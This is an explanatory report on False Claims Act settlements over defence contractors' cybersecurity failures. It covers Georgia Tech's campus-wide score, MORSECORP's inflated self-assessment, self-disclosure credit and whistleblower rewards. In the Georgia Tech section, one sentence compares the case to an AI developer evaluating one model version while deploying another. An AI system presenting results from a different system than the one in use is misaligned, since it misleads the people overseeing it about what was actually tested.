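The compliance analyst who drafted the plan had also suggested installing antivirus software. The professor who directed the lab called that a "nonstarter" in a November 2019 email. Georgia Tech's policy allowed a substitute only where antivirus software was too difficult or impractical to install, and the head of IT testified that the professor's opposition was the only obstacle. According to the analyst, the compliance team gave in to pressure from the university's leadership and let the lab rely instead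 on measures such as the campus firewall.

The head of IT believed the firewall scanned for viruses but later learned that this feature had never been on. Even a working scanner would not have protected laptops when researchers took them out of the lab and used them on other networks. Former employees told investigators that professors who brought in large contracts were treated like "star quarterbacks" and could resist rules they found burdensome.

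Koza found the problem by chance in November 2021, when the lab asked him to open one of its servers to the internet and he saw that it lacked the required security software, according to Craig and Koza's *Complaint* (2022). The lab's system administrator replied that the security plan provided an exemption. The compliance team told Koza that the lab had none, although the plan stated that the lab was not using the software.

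Koza took the matter to Rebecca Caravati, general manager of the Georgia Tech Research Corporation, the non-profit that signs the university's research contracts and sends the invoices. She asked the accountants to stop billing for the first contract, because an invoice sent during a known violation could count as a false claim. Within days the lab had the antivirus software that its director had refused for two years.

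Fear of the FCA therefore worked quickly once someone who controlled the money knew about the violation, but it did less to make the university disclose it. According to the government, Georgia Tech never told the Pentagon about the missing software or refunded any of the earlier payments. Craig and Koza alleged that billing resumed before the lab had fixed its security problems, and that they faced growing retaliation as they pressed the matter internally over several months.

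They also described why the university's own checks had failed. Its assessors lacked the training to judge whether a lab met a given control, and they felt pressure to find the lab's existing practices compliant. When they couldn't verify something, they took the IT staff's word for it. The lab's plan listed a disk-encryption program as protection against malicious software, which disk encryption doesn't stop. On other plans, the assessors decided that a requirement to end idle sessions "(automatically)" made automation optional, because the word was in parentheses.

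The system administrators who supplied the evidence worked for the professors and chose which evidence to show, so the university relied on self-attestation internally before it attested anything to the government.

### A score for a system that did not exist

Under the new award rule, Georgia Tech needed a score on file to remain eligible for contracts. Its contracting office told the compliance team to write a security plan for the whole campus, score it and post the result. The head of the team knew that the campus could not have a single score because it had hundreds of independent computer systems, including one in most labs.

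The team instead wrote a model plan for a lab that had adopted all of the university's standard security solutions exactly as designed. The team scored this imaginary lab as it would any other and got 98. On December 3, 2020, it posted that score for the "enterprise" and gave the end of 2021 as the date for closing the remaining gaps.

The government did not challenge the arithmetic, and 98 may well have been the right score for the model. But the rule required a score for each system relevant to a contract. A contracting officer who saw 98 in the database would naturally assume it described the computers Georgia Tech used for the research. Caravati testified that she had warned colleagues that a campus score could mislead the government. She said they wanted the money from the contracts.

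A former security chief who approved the labs' actual plans testified that practically every one departed from the model somewhere. The Astrolavos Lab departed from it on antivirus software. Under the Pentagon's weights, the three main requirements to install, update and run such software are worth 13 points. Georgia Tech never calculated the lab's score, but if the lab had otherwise matched the model, it would have scored 85 in December 2020. The computers outside its plan would probably have lowered the score further.

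An accurate score of 85 would have satisfied the award rule as well as the 98 did. The campus score was useful mainly because a single entry kept every lab eligible without anyone having to assess hundreds of systems. That motive is less sinister than hiding a terrible score, but the single entry left the Pentagon with no real information about any of the labs.

A correctly calculated score can still mislead if it describes a different system from the one used for the work. The same can happen when an AI developer evaluates one version of a model and deploys another. To catch this, a reviewer has to find out which system was scored and compare it with the one in use. The Pentagon's database did show that the score covered an "enterprise" and came from a campus plan, and an official who knew how universities run their labs might have asked about that. But contractors did not have to post the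 plan itself.

Georgia Tech signed the first contract four years before it posted the score, so the score could not have helped it win that contract. The government based its case on that contract on the missing controls. The score mattered more for Smoke. In July 2022, as part of the bid, an official of the research corporation signed a statement that the corporation met the requirement to have current scores on file for the relevant systems. The government said DARPA relied on both that statement and the score of 98.

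### The fundamental research defence

Georgia Tech asked the judge to dismiss the suit in October 2024. It argued that it had performed fundamental research, which researchers are normally free to publish. On this view, the Astrolavos Lab handled none of the sensitive information that DFARS 7012 protects, so it needed neither a security plan nor a score, and its failure to produce them could not make an invoice false.

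Georgia Tech had already said publicly that the case had nothing to do with protected government secrets. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Tech, affiliate GTRC hit with federal whistleblower cybersecurity lawsuit* reports that the university said the government had told it the research required no cybersecurity restrictions, that the government had itself publicised the findings, and that there had been no breach or leak.

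The Smoke contract gives this defence some support, because DARPA originally awarded it for fundamental research only. But the Department of Justice alleged that the lab had asked for access to protected information before the signing. A month later the parties added tasks that were not fundamental research, along with the accompanying security clauses. In August 2023 the lab's director nevertheless signed a document stating that the contract involved no protected information. The government called that statement false and cited his slides for the project's first meeting, at least four of which were marked as protected information.

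On the first contract, the government relied heavily on the lab's own messages. The contract included the full text of DFARS 7012 and restricted publication. In 2019 the director wrote that he could share his slides only with the DARPA team and the Air Force's contracting officer. As the contract ended, he told the head of IT, who listed eight machines that needed wiping, to remove protected information from the servers. The government counted invoices as false only from May 2019, the date of a presentation with restricted distribution. That reduced the disputed billing on this contract to $10.2 million.

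The government also had an argument that did not depend on the lab holding sensitive defence information. Both contracts incorporated a basic security clause that applies to federal contractors generally. The clause covers any non-public information that a contractor receives or produces under a contract, and it requires protection against malicious software. The missing antivirus software would therefore have been a violation, although the clause would not have made the campus score false.

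Georgia Tech also argued that its invoices did not expressly certify compliance with the cybersecurity clauses and made no specific claims about the goods or services (Crowell & Moring, *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags*, 2025). The government's complaint had already alleged that every invoice certified that the charges were in accordance with the award documents. A judge would have had to decide whether such a general certification covered the antivirus requirements.

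The university also argued that the Pentagon did not treat cybersecurity as essential to the bargain. It said officials had never asked about its controls or tried to verify the score, and had kept paying despite knowing of the alleged violations. According to Arnold & Porter's *School’s Back in Session* (2025), the government answered that "common sense" showed the requirements were material, especially for a lab working on ways to identify hackers. The government's complaint said the Pentagon could not inspect some 220,000 contractors every three years, so it needed them to report accurately.

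The government had the better argument on verification. If a contractor's attestation were immaterial because the Pentagon had failed to check it, the FCA could hardly ever be used against false self-attestations.

The continued payments are harder to explain. DARPA paid in full a Smoke invoice dated April 2024, two months after the Justice Department joined the suit. It did send Georgia Tech a formal notice that August, demanding that it fix any deficiencies within 30 days and reserving the right to end the contract. A jury might have wondered why the notice came only two weeks before the government filed its complaint. As in the Aerojet case, much would have depended on what the officials who approved the payments knew.

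The absence of a breach was a weaker defence to liability, because a contractor can be liable under the FCA without one. The government did not claim that anyone had stolen data from the lab, but it alleged that the lab had failed to monitor for intrusions, which makes it hard to be confident that none occurred. The absence of a known breach was probably more useful to Georgia Tech in negotiating damages.

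### The $875,000 settlement

Georgia Tech again argued for dismissal in January 2025, saying the government had not adequately explained how the rules applied to it, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. Georgia Tech Research Corporation*. The judge never ruled on dismissal. After mediation, the parties told him on May 28 that they had a tentative deal, as Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reports.

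In the settlement of September 29, 2025, the research corporation agreed to pay $875,000. Half of that was restitution, so the total amounts to double damages with no penalties. Craig and Koza received $201,250 of it, or 23 percent, and the corporation dealt with their legal fees in a separate agreement. The settlement came a little over three years after they filed the suit and nearly five years after the university posted the score.

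The restitution was only about 2 percent of the $19.5 million in invoices that the government had called false. The Justice Department did not explain how it reached the amount. Crowell & Moring pointed to the modest value of the contracts and the strength of the defence, and thought the complaint had some risk of being dismissed. That risk probably came from the arguments about the invoices and materiality. On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to accept the government's factual allegations, and the complaint quoted staff discussing how to delete protected information, so Georgia Tech would have struggled to show that the lab held none.

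In the agreement, the research corporation "strictly denies" the allegations. The government permanently dropped its claims, but it kept the right to pursue individuals, bring criminal charges and bar the corporation from future contracts. It also reserved any claims over the systems of the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a separate applied research division. Neither Georgia Tech nor Penn State had to take corrective action as part of its settlement, according to Report on Research Compliance.

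Other universities therefore have no ruling on when the fundamental research defence works, or on whether a campus-wide score is a false statement about a particular lab. A contract may contain the security clause even though the researchers believe all their results are open, so the safest course is to get the agency's position in writing before work begins. Georgia Tech's experience is also a good reason not to post a campus-wide score. Arnold & Porter counted the settlement as the fourteenth under the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, and found that no defendant had litigated beyond a motion to dismiss. Bracker said in late 2025 that her firm had more than a dozen other cybersecurity suits under seal.

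## MORSECORP, LOGZONE and Aero Turbine: how wrong self-assessments came to light

Georgia Tech's score of 98 may have been accurate for the laboratory it described, but that laboratory did not exist. MORSECORP, a contractor to the Army and the Air Force, and LOGZONE, which works for the Navy, posted near-perfect scores for real systems. Assessors later scored those systems 246 and 280 points lower, respectively. Aero Turbine, which repairs jet engines for the Air Force, had never compared its system with the standard.

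An employee told the government about MORSECORP's score, Aero Turbine reported its own failings, and government assessors found the problem at LOGZONE. How each problem came to light made some difference to what the company paid, but less than one might expect.

### MORSECORP: a consultant's finding and a security chief's suit

MORSECORP (MORSE), a privately held company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, posted an assessment score of 104 on January 21, 2021. In May 2022 it hired a cybersecurity consultant to look for gaps, and on July 27 the consultant reported a score of -142. According to MORSE's settlement agreement, the consultant found that the company had implemented only about 22 percent of the controls. The consultant proposed 72 plans of action, 59 of which dealt at least partly with documentation.

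MORSE left its score of 104 in the Pentagon's database. On January 19, 2023, almost six months after the consultant's report, Kevin Berich filed a *qui tam* suit against the company and its chief executive. Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* identifies Berich as MORSE's head of security. His lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative say his concerns included inflated scores, the lack of a consolidated security plan, and the use of cloud services that did not meet federal requirements. He also accused MORSE of misleading the larger contractors it worked for and of withholding the consultant's finding, according to JD Supra's *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The consultant worked for MORSE and reported to it, so it took an insider to bring the matter to the government.

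The government served a subpoena on March 9, 2023. On June 15, nearly eleven months after learning that the 104 was wrong, MORSE replaced it with a third-party score of 57. It then posted 82 in October and 110 in May 2024. It never posted the -142, so a contracting officer who followed the database would have seen the company slip from 104 to 57 and then recover. MORSE may have been waiting for a better score, but the agreement gives no reason for the delay.

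MORSE agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million and, unlike the other defendants so far, admitted many of the facts. It accepted responsibility for the two scores and the dates on which it posted and received them. It also admitted that it had used an outside email host until September 2022 without ensuring that the host met the required standards, and that from January 2018 to February 2023 it had not fully implemented the controls, including some of the most heavily weighted.

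MORSE did not admit that its invoices were false or that it had known they were, and both points remain the government's contentions. The admitted dates come close to proving knowledge for the months after July 2022, but they don't show what MORSE believed when it first posted a score of 104. MORSE also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan until January 21, 2021, the day it posted that score. If it had only just finished the plan, it can't have spent long checking its systems against it.

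Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) identifies this as the first FCA settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a lower outside assessment. The government's claims also covered the three years before MORSE posted any score, starting in January 2018, and for those years they were based on the missing controls, the missing plan and the email host.

### LOGZONE: an assessment by the Pentagon

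LOGZONE, of Huntsville, Alabama, handles property and inventory for the Naval Oceanographic Command at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. On October 13, 2021, it posted what its settlement agreement calls a "perfect" score of 110. DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment team, completed its own assessment on February 2, 2024, and gave the company a score of -170. The Justice Department's announcement included only the -170 score.

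Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) says the two scores were less than four months apart, but the dates in the agreement show a gap of two years and nearly four months. A network's security can deteriorate in that time, but a loss of 280 of the 313 available points would be remarkable. The government also contended that LOGZONE had not fully implemented the controls at any time since May 2021.

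DIBCAC made only a "Medium" assessment, based mainly on the company's security plan, so a gap of this size was apparently visible in the paperwork. LOGZONE's contracts gave the Pentagon the right to make such an assessment. The agreement does not explain why DIBCAC chose this company or why it took more than two years to assess it.

LOGZONE agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144, without any finding or admission of liability. Neither the announcement nor the settlement agreement mentions a whistleblower. Foley & Lardner's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* describes the case as the direct result of a government audit and a referral to the Justice Department.

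The government contended that LOGZONE's invoices were false because the company had billed the Navy while knowing that it had not implemented the controls. It did not cite the posted score of 110 as a reason. Leaving the score out probably made the case simpler. The Navy awarded the earlier of the two contracts in March 2021, more than six months before LOGZONE posted the score, so the score cannot have helped to win it. It could have helped to win the November 2022 contract.

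LOGZONE also had an argument that MORSE lacked. Its disputed invoices ran until March 8, 2025, thirteen months after the Pentagon's assessors had scored it at -170, and the Navy kept paying. Under *Escobar*, that counts against materiality if the officials knew. *What We Know About DOJ's New FCA Enforcement Priorities* (Robinson, McCall and Maddoux, 2026) reports that Brenna Jenny, who oversees FCA enforcement, explained in February 2026 how defendants could persuade her department with this argument: they should show that the employees who ran the particular contract knew the full extent of the conduct when they paid. The score came from DIBCAC, which belongs to the Defense Contract Management Agency, not the Navy, and the agreement does not record when the Navy's contracting staff heard about it.

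An official assessment therefore helps the government prove that a contractor knew about its failings from that day on, but it also makes it harder for the government to claim that it didn't know about them itself. The work of MORSE's consultant also helped show what the company knew, but it didn't create that difficulty for the government, because the Pentagon knew no more than before.

### Companies that reported themselves

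The Air Force hired Aero Turbine, of Stockton, California, in January 2017 to repair and maintain J85 turbojet engines. The company kept sensitive information for this work in an online management system. Aero Turbine had measures to keep technical data from foreigners, as export-control law requires, and assumed that these also satisfied the cybersecurity clause. According to the settlement agreement, neither Aero Turbine nor Gallant Capital Partners, the private equity firm that controlled it from January 2019, had verified whether the system met the controls in NIST SP 800-171.

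The disputed billing ran from January 2018 to February 2020, before the Pentagon required contractors to post scores, so Aero Turbine had not posted a false one. It had instead failed to check its cybersecurity. The government still said it had knowingly submitted false claims, which fits the False Claims Act because the Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge.

In June and July 2019, a Gallant employee who was helping Aero Turbine improve the system gave files from it to staff of a software company in Egypt, who were not authorised to receive protected information. Gallant did not hold the Air Force contract, but a company can violate the FCA by causing someone else's false claim. In July 2025, Gallant and Aero Turbine agreed to pay $1.75 million without admitting liability, and the government could collect the whole sum from either one. HaystackID describes this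 as the first cybersecurity settlement under the Act to include a private equity owner as a defendant.

Aero Turbine had sent the government two written disclosures. It and Gallant also identified the people responsible and shared their own investigation's findings, with the source of each fact. The acting U.S. attorney commended the companies in the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* and encouraged others to follow their example.

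Verizon's business networking arm had set that example in 2023. It sold federal agencies a service for connecting securely to the public internet, through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The service did not completely satisfy three controls, which Arnold & Porter's *It’s Not Just About Personal Health Information* (2023) lists as the security of domain names, the real-time capture of all traffic in and out, and certain kinds of encryption. Verizon discovered the problem in a compliance review it had started on its own initiative, according to Carlton Fields' *Verizon False Claims Act Settlement Signals DOJ’s Sustained Focus on Cybersecurity-Related Violations*.

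Verizon reported this in writing to the GSA's inspector general and disclosed more as its investigation went on. It told the agency in 2020, according to a company statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Verizon to pay $4.1M for cybersecurity lapses* (2023). Verizon also installed substitute controls, invested in its compliance systems and removed a manager who had supervised the area. It settled in September 2023 for $4,091,317, again without admitting liability.

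Verizon reported itself, but its case still took about three years from disclosure to settlement. MORSE settled a little over two years after Berich sued, and LOGZONE settled a little over two years after DIBCAC's assessment.

### What earns credit with the Justice Department

Verizon and Aero Turbine both received credit under a policy that the Department of Justice adopted in May 2019. The policy appears in *Commercial Litigation*, a chapter of the department's manual for its lawyers. A defendant can earn credit by voluntarily disclosing misconduct, cooperating with an investigation, or fixing what went wrong. To earn the most credit, it generally has to do all three and identify everyone substantially involved.

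Cooperation can mean preserving documents, making employees available for interviews, helping to calculate the government's loss, admitting liability or accepting responsibility. A company can cooperate without giving up the confidentiality of its communications with its lawyers.

The department usually gives credit by seeking lower penalties or a lower multiple of damages. Because it rarely seeks penalties in a settlement, the credit mostly lowers the multiple. The department can also inform the agency that decides whether to bar the company from future contracts, which may be worth more to a large contractor than the discount.

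The government must still recover its full loss, including interest, the cost of the investigation and any whistleblower's share. Department lawyers give no credit to a company that conceals senior managers' involvement. They also give no credit for merely responding to a subpoena or for disclosing something that investigators were about to discover. MORSE corrected its score in June 2023, three months after its subpoena, so the correction would have been a poor basis for claiming voluntary disclosure.

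The policy does not count disclosing information as cooperation if the law already requires a company to disclose it, and federal procurement rules require contractors to report credible evidence of certain violations and significant overpayments. A strict reading could therefore deny credit to many of the companies the policy is meant to encourage. Verizon and Aero Turbine still received credit, so the department does not seem to apply this rule very strictly to cybersecurity disclosures, though the companies may also have earned the credit through their other actions.

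### What self-reporting appears to save

Each of these agreements states how much of the payment is restitution, the part that compensates the government for its loss. Dividing the total payment by the restitution gives the settlement multiple. Georgia Tech's settlement is another comparison.

| Settlement | How the government learned | Restitution | Total paid | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2023 | Company disclosed | $2,727,545 | $4,091,317 | 1.50 |
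| MORSE, 2025 | Head of security sued | $2,300,000 | $4,600,000 | 2.00 |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant, 2025 | Company disclosed | $1,150,000 | $1,750,000 | 1.52 |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | Security staff sued | $437,500 | $875,000 | 2.00 |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | DIBCAC assessed | $253,572 | $507,144 | 2.00 |

The companies that reported themselves paid about 1.5 times the stated loss, while the others paid exactly double, so the discount was roughly a quarter. Crowell & Moring's *Civil Cyber-Fraud Settlement Highlights Potential for Cooperation Credit* (2023) estimates that it saved Verizon more than $1.3 million. Aero Turbine and Gallant would have paid $2.3 million at double the loss, so they saved $550,000. MORSE would have saved $1.15 million at 1.5 times the loss, and it might also have avoided the $198,616 it paid to Berich's lawyers.

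This evidence comes from only two discounted settlements, and both companies also cooperated and fixed their problems, so disclosure alone may earn a smaller discount. Admissions alone seem to earn little. MORSE accepted responsibility for damaging facts, which the policy lists as a form of cooperation, and still paid double damages.

The restitution figure matters at least as much as the multiple applied to it, and the parties negotiate it with little explanation. LOGZONE's restitution was 37 percent of the $682,193 it had received under its contracts, while Georgia Tech's was about 2 percent of the invoices the government had called false. A defendant that argues its restitution down by a quarter saves as much as Verizon did by reporting itself, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

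The discount costs the government less than it appears to in the table. After Berich received $851,000 of MORSE's payment, the government kept about 1.63 times its stated loss. Aero Turbine and Gallant paid 1.52 times the stated loss, and the government kept all of it because there was no whistleblower to reward.

Companies have a weak financial incentive to come forward. Suppose a contractor has fixed its network and stopped the false billing, but past invoices have cost the government $1 million. If it discloses, it can expect to pay about $1.5 million. If it stays silent, it pays about $2 million if the government finds out and nothing otherwise. On those figures alone, staying silent has the lower expected cost unless the chance of discovery is above 75 percent. If the contractor expects a court to award triple damages, the threshold falls to 50 percent, ignoring penalties.

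Legal fees and the risk of losing future contracts lower the threshold further, as does the number of people who know about the problem. At MORSE, at least the consultant and whoever in the company received the report knew, and the head of security was well placed to find out. But a firm has little financial reason to report a problem that only two or three loyal managers understand. The policy helps least when detection is near, because a company gets no credit if it waits to reveal a problem until investigators are about to find it.

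The statute's own discount for reporting within 30 days adds almost nothing to this incentive, because it lowers damages only to double the loss, and companies that never reported anything already settle for that amount.

### Why liability sharpens when a company learns its score is wrong

Under *SuperValu*, courts ask what a defendant believed when it submitted each claim. A contractor can therefore send one invoice innocently and the next fraudulently without changing anything about its network.

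For MORSE's invoices before July 27, 2022, the government would have had to prove that the company knew of the missing controls or recklessly ignored the risk. It had some evidence, since a company almost certainly knows when it has no security plan. For later invoices, the government also had a dated report from an expert MORSE had chosen. The 246-point gap was too wide to be explained by a difference in judgement. MORSE's next posted scores also came from third parties.

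The obvious response to the report would have been for MORSE to post the score of -142. The award rule allowed this, although an officer who saw that score would surely have asked questions. Posting it would have ended the concealment, and if officials had kept paying afterward, MORSE would have gained the materiality argument that LOGZONE had. The invoices would still have been improper, because the contracts required the controls.

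How quickly a contractor has to correct its score is less clear. The award rule accepted a score up to three years old, and MORSE could have argued that its January 2021 score was valid until January 2024. But the clause called for a "current" assessment, and the company already had a newer one. MORSE settled before any court ruled on this. The Justice Department considered nearly eleven months too long but has not published a deadline.

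Correcting the score also does nothing about money the contractor has already received. A company that discovers it owes the government a refund and keeps the money may be liable for a reverse false claim. Gibson Dunn describes two health-care settlements from 2026 in which companies' own reviews had found the error. An operator of psychiatric hospitals agreed to pay $32 million over allegations that it had kept Medicare payments after its consultants identified them as overpayments. A health insurer agreed to pay $117.7 million, partly over allegations that it did not withdraw diagnosis codes its reviewers had found to be unsupported. Medicare has its own rules on overpayments, so the parallel with defence contracts is loose, but the hospital operator allegedly learned of its error from consultants much as MORSE learned of its own from the report it received.

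### Whether this discourages honest assessments

A cautious executive could draw the unhelpful lesson from MORSE that it is safer not to commission a candid assessment. The company paid for one, and the result became some of the best evidence against it. A competitor that never hired a consultant would have no such document for an employee to take to a lawyer.

The other settlements are less reassuring for the executive. Aero Turbine had not checked its system, and the government still treated its claims as knowing. The LOGZONE agreement mentions no outside assessment before DIBCAC's, and LOGZONE paid the same multiple as MORSE. Verizon looked for and found its own problem, and it paid less. The credit policy also lets department lawyers consider whether a company already had an effective compliance programme when they decide whether it acted knowingly, so regular checking can help a contractor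 later found to have made a mistake. MORSE got into trouble for how it handled the consultant's report, and a company that acted on such a report at once would be in a far better position.

This answer works well for companies that already suspect something is wrong. They are at risk whether they check or not, because ignoring a serious suspicion is reckless. It works less well for companies that have only been careless. The FCA does not punish ordinary negligence, so a contractor that miscalculated its score in good faith owes nothing under the Act while it remains unaware of the mistake. Once a consultant points out the mistake, the contractor has to tell its customer or face liability for every later invoice. Some companies will reasonably prefer not to ask for an honest assessment, even though they would benefit most from one.

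Companies can also assess themselves in a way that leaves less evidence for a plaintiff to find. Robinson and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, advise contractors to consider "periodic, privileged assessments" of their data. If a contractor's lawyers commission the review, its communications with them may stay out of a later lawsuit. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, such as an unencrypted laptop. But it gives companies a reason to limit assessment reports to a few people, which is likely to exclude the engineers who might otherwise notice that the posted score had not changed.

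The settlements cannot show how many contractors have avoided an assessment for these reasons, because a company that never commissions one has no assessment results to find. The incentive is weaker when the contractor has no choice about the assessor. Declining to hire a consultant would not have kept LOGZONE ignorant, because DIBCAC had a contractual right to assess it.

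## ILC Dover and Zafirov: what whistleblowers are paid, and whether their suits are constitutional

ILC Dover, a Delaware company that makes spacesuits, agreed in November 2026 to pay $13 million over its handling of sensitive information for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. A related company, ILC Astrospace, joined the settlement. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies sent invoices while knowing they had not met the cybersecurity requirements in their contracts. The companies did not admit liability.

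The government alleged that ILC used an outside company to store sensitive data in the cloud without proper safeguards (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). DFARS 7012 lets contractors store protected information in the cloud if they make sure the provider meets standards equivalent to those for the government's own cloud suppliers. An ordinary business account may not meet this requirement even if its security is good, because nobody has checked it against those standards. Penn State and MORSE faced much the same allegation.

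ILC also allegedly failed to write and update a security plan for each system that held protected information. Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, brought the suit and will receive $2.35 million.

### Whether $13 million is a record

Root's lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative called the settlement a record in *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026). Smoak's *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M* (2026), written for another law firm that represents whistleblowers, calls it the largest reported FCA cybersecurity settlement in the past two years.

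Hill ASC, an IT staffing company in Maryland, agreed in July 2025 to pay at least $14.75 million, more than ILC did, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland IT Company Agrees to Pay $14.75M to Resolve Alleged False Claims* (2025). ILC therefore holds the record only if Hill's was not a cybersecurity case.

Most of the allegations against Hill were about ordinary overcharging. In the settlement agreement, the government contended that Hill had billed the Treasury and the Justice Department for fees its contract did not allow and for staff who lacked the required education or experience, and that it had left out a 5 percent discount for prompt payment. The only allegation related to cybersecurity was that Hill had billed for work that may have included specialised cybersecurity services, although it had never passed the oral evaluation that the General Services Administration requires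 of companies selling them. The government did not accuse Hill of leaving anyone's information unprotected.

Many people still counted the Hill settlement as a cybersecurity case. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate promised to "continue to pursue cyber fraud" when he announced it, and the law blog Inside Government Contracts covered it in *Recent Cybersecurity FCA Settlement Demonstrates Heightened FCA Risk to Government Contractors* (2025). If Hill is included, ILC's settlement is the second largest. The lawyers' claim appears to hold if the list includes only contractors that allegedly failed to protect government information, since ILC's settlement is much larger than Aerojet's $9 million settlement.

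Hill's total also reflects what the company could afford. It agreed to pay $8 million immediately and $6.75 million over time, plus 2.5 percent of its annual revenue above $18.8 million through 2029. The agreement does not divide the money among the allegations, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell how much was for cybersecurity.

### Who pays when a contractor changes hands

Ingersoll Rand, an industrial manufacturer, bought ILC Dover in June 2024. Its spokesperson told Starks that Ingersoll Rand learned of the matter after the purchase and that ILC complied with the requirements by October 2024. If that is right, the new owner took about four months to fix problems that had allegedly lasted six years, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the earlier delay. The fixes did not remove any liability for invoices ILC had already sent.

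A company's buyer usually takes on this kind of liability. If the buyer purchases the shares, the company remains the same legal person and still owes what it owed before. A buyer that takes only the assets can often leave old liabilities with the seller, though courts make exceptions, such as when the buyer is really the same business under a new name. The two sides can agree on who will pay an old claim, but their agreement does not bind the government.

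Nightwing, an intelligence and cybersecurity company, had to join a settlement over events that predated it. The Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4 Million* describes allegations that Raytheon and a subsidiary never wrote a security plan for an internal development system used for 29 defence contracts and subcontracts, and that they failed to meet other requirements for the system. The alleged conduct ended in 2021. Raytheon's parent, RTX, sold the business in March 2024, and it became part of Nightwing. Brading's *Price of Fraud*, an article for the Air Force's investigators, explains that Nightwing had no part in the violations and was in the settlement because it had inherited the business.

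The whistleblower had sued Raytheon in August 2021, but the case was still under seal when RTX sold the business, so a buyer searching the court records in early 2024 would not have found it. RTX may well have known of the investigation by then, but to be sure, a buyer would have had to examine the development system itself.

Rachel Tenney, a former employee, sued Honeywell International in 2022. Honeywell's aerospace division became a separate public company on June 29, 2026. About two months later, the new company agreed to pay $2,042,518, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026).

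Companies that buy a contractor can inherit its liability, which gives them a reason to check its attestations. The Pentagon has reason to check them too, but has mostly lacked the staff. Buyers also have unusual access, since they can ask for the security plan and scan results before signing. Ingersoll Rand's account suggests that buyers don't always find the problem in time, or perhaps don't look for it.

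### What the relators received, and how long they waited

Johnson Controls, which supplies heating and air-conditioning equipment, settled for $5 million in the same month as ILC. The allegations covered January 2018 to August 2025 and involved contracts with NASA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Justice. According to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, the company allegedly failed to control access to protected information because it did not know enough about its own systems. Its security plan and plans for fixing weaknesses were also allegedly inadequate. The settlement resolved suits by two whistleblowers, Kelly Vance and David Thomas, and Vance receives $850,000 of it.

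| Settlement | Relator and former job | Company paid | Relator receives | Share | Time from suit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | Branson Kenneth Fowler Sr., director of engineering | $8,400,000 | $1,512,000 | 18.0% | 3 years 8 months |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | Rachel Tenney, employee | $2,042,518 | $375,823 | 18.4% | 4 years 5 months |
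| ILC, November 2026 | Philip Root, director of cybersecurity | $13,000,000 | $2,350,000 | 18.1% | About 2 years |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | Kelly Vance, manager of data security governance | $5,000,000 | $850,000 | 17.0% | About 2 years |

Fowler filed his complaint on August 31, 2021, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Another False Claims Act Case*. Tenney filed on March 25, 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026). The much less precise figure of about two years for Root and Vance comes from Policy Authority's *Cyber Settlements Put Audit Trails Under Scrutiny*, an article by a compliance-software vendor.

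All four shares fall in the lower half of the 15 to 25 percent range for cases the government takes over. Berich's share of the MORSE settlement was also about 18.5 percent. Markus received more from Aerojet's $9 million than Root will from ILC's $13 million, because the government declined to take over Markus's case.

Because the percentage is nearly fixed, a relator's reward depends mostly on the size of the settlement, which in turn depends on the size of the contracts and how the parties estimate the government's loss. Craig and Koza gave the government the material for a 99-page complaint against Georgia Tech and shared $201,250. Root will receive nearly twelve times that amount. His case may have been worse, but outsiders cannot tell from the reward.

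In a smaller case, the money may not justify the risk of suing. If Tenney's lawyers took 40 percent, a common contingency fee, she would have about $225,000 left before tax, or roughly $51,000 for each year she waited. A security specialist who lost a job over a suit could easily lose more than that in salary. Tenney would also have had no assurance of receiving anything when she filed.

Fowler sued as "Doe", but the Justice Department named him when it announced the settlement. A relator may therefore stay anonymous only until the case succeeds, when other employers are most likely to notice.

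During the wait, the government may also keep receiving false information. Honeywell's alleged false claims continued until December 2023, twenty-one months after Tenney sued. Those alleged against Johnson Controls continued until August 2025, well after Vance sued if Policy Authority's estimate is right. Because a complaint is secret at first, filing it does not by itself make the company fix anything. Even at the end, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Honeywell Order to Unseal* (2026) released only a redacted version of Tenney's complaint.

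It is slightly unclear how many of Honeywell's networks her case covered. The Justice Department referred to one, while *Cybersecurity Whistleblower received over $375,800 Reward* (2026), by her lawyers at TZ Legal, names two, the Grey Network and the Gold Network.

### Why these employees could see the gap

As director of cybersecurity, Root would normally have been responsible for the plans that ILC allegedly failed to write, so he could hardly have missed their absence. Vance ran the programme that governed data security at Johnson Controls, where the main allegation was that the company did not know enough about its own systems to control who saw what. Unlike ordinary users of their companies' networks, both men could compare what the contracts required with what the companies had.

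The relator does not have to work in security. Fowler was an engineering director, and the Raytheon case was about a system for development work. Someone in his position could plausibly know which contracts depended on the system and that it had no security plan. Jaime Gomez, who started a case against the contractor Swiss Automation, had been its quality control manager. He will receive roughly $65,000, according to Constantine Cannon.

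Root held the job from 2022 to 2025, according to Policy Authority, but the alleged failures at ILC began in 2018. For about four years, whoever handled security there either missed the problem or did not bring a successful suit over it. This kind of enforcement requires an insider who both has access and decides that reporting is worth the trouble.

### Whether rewards bring insiders forward

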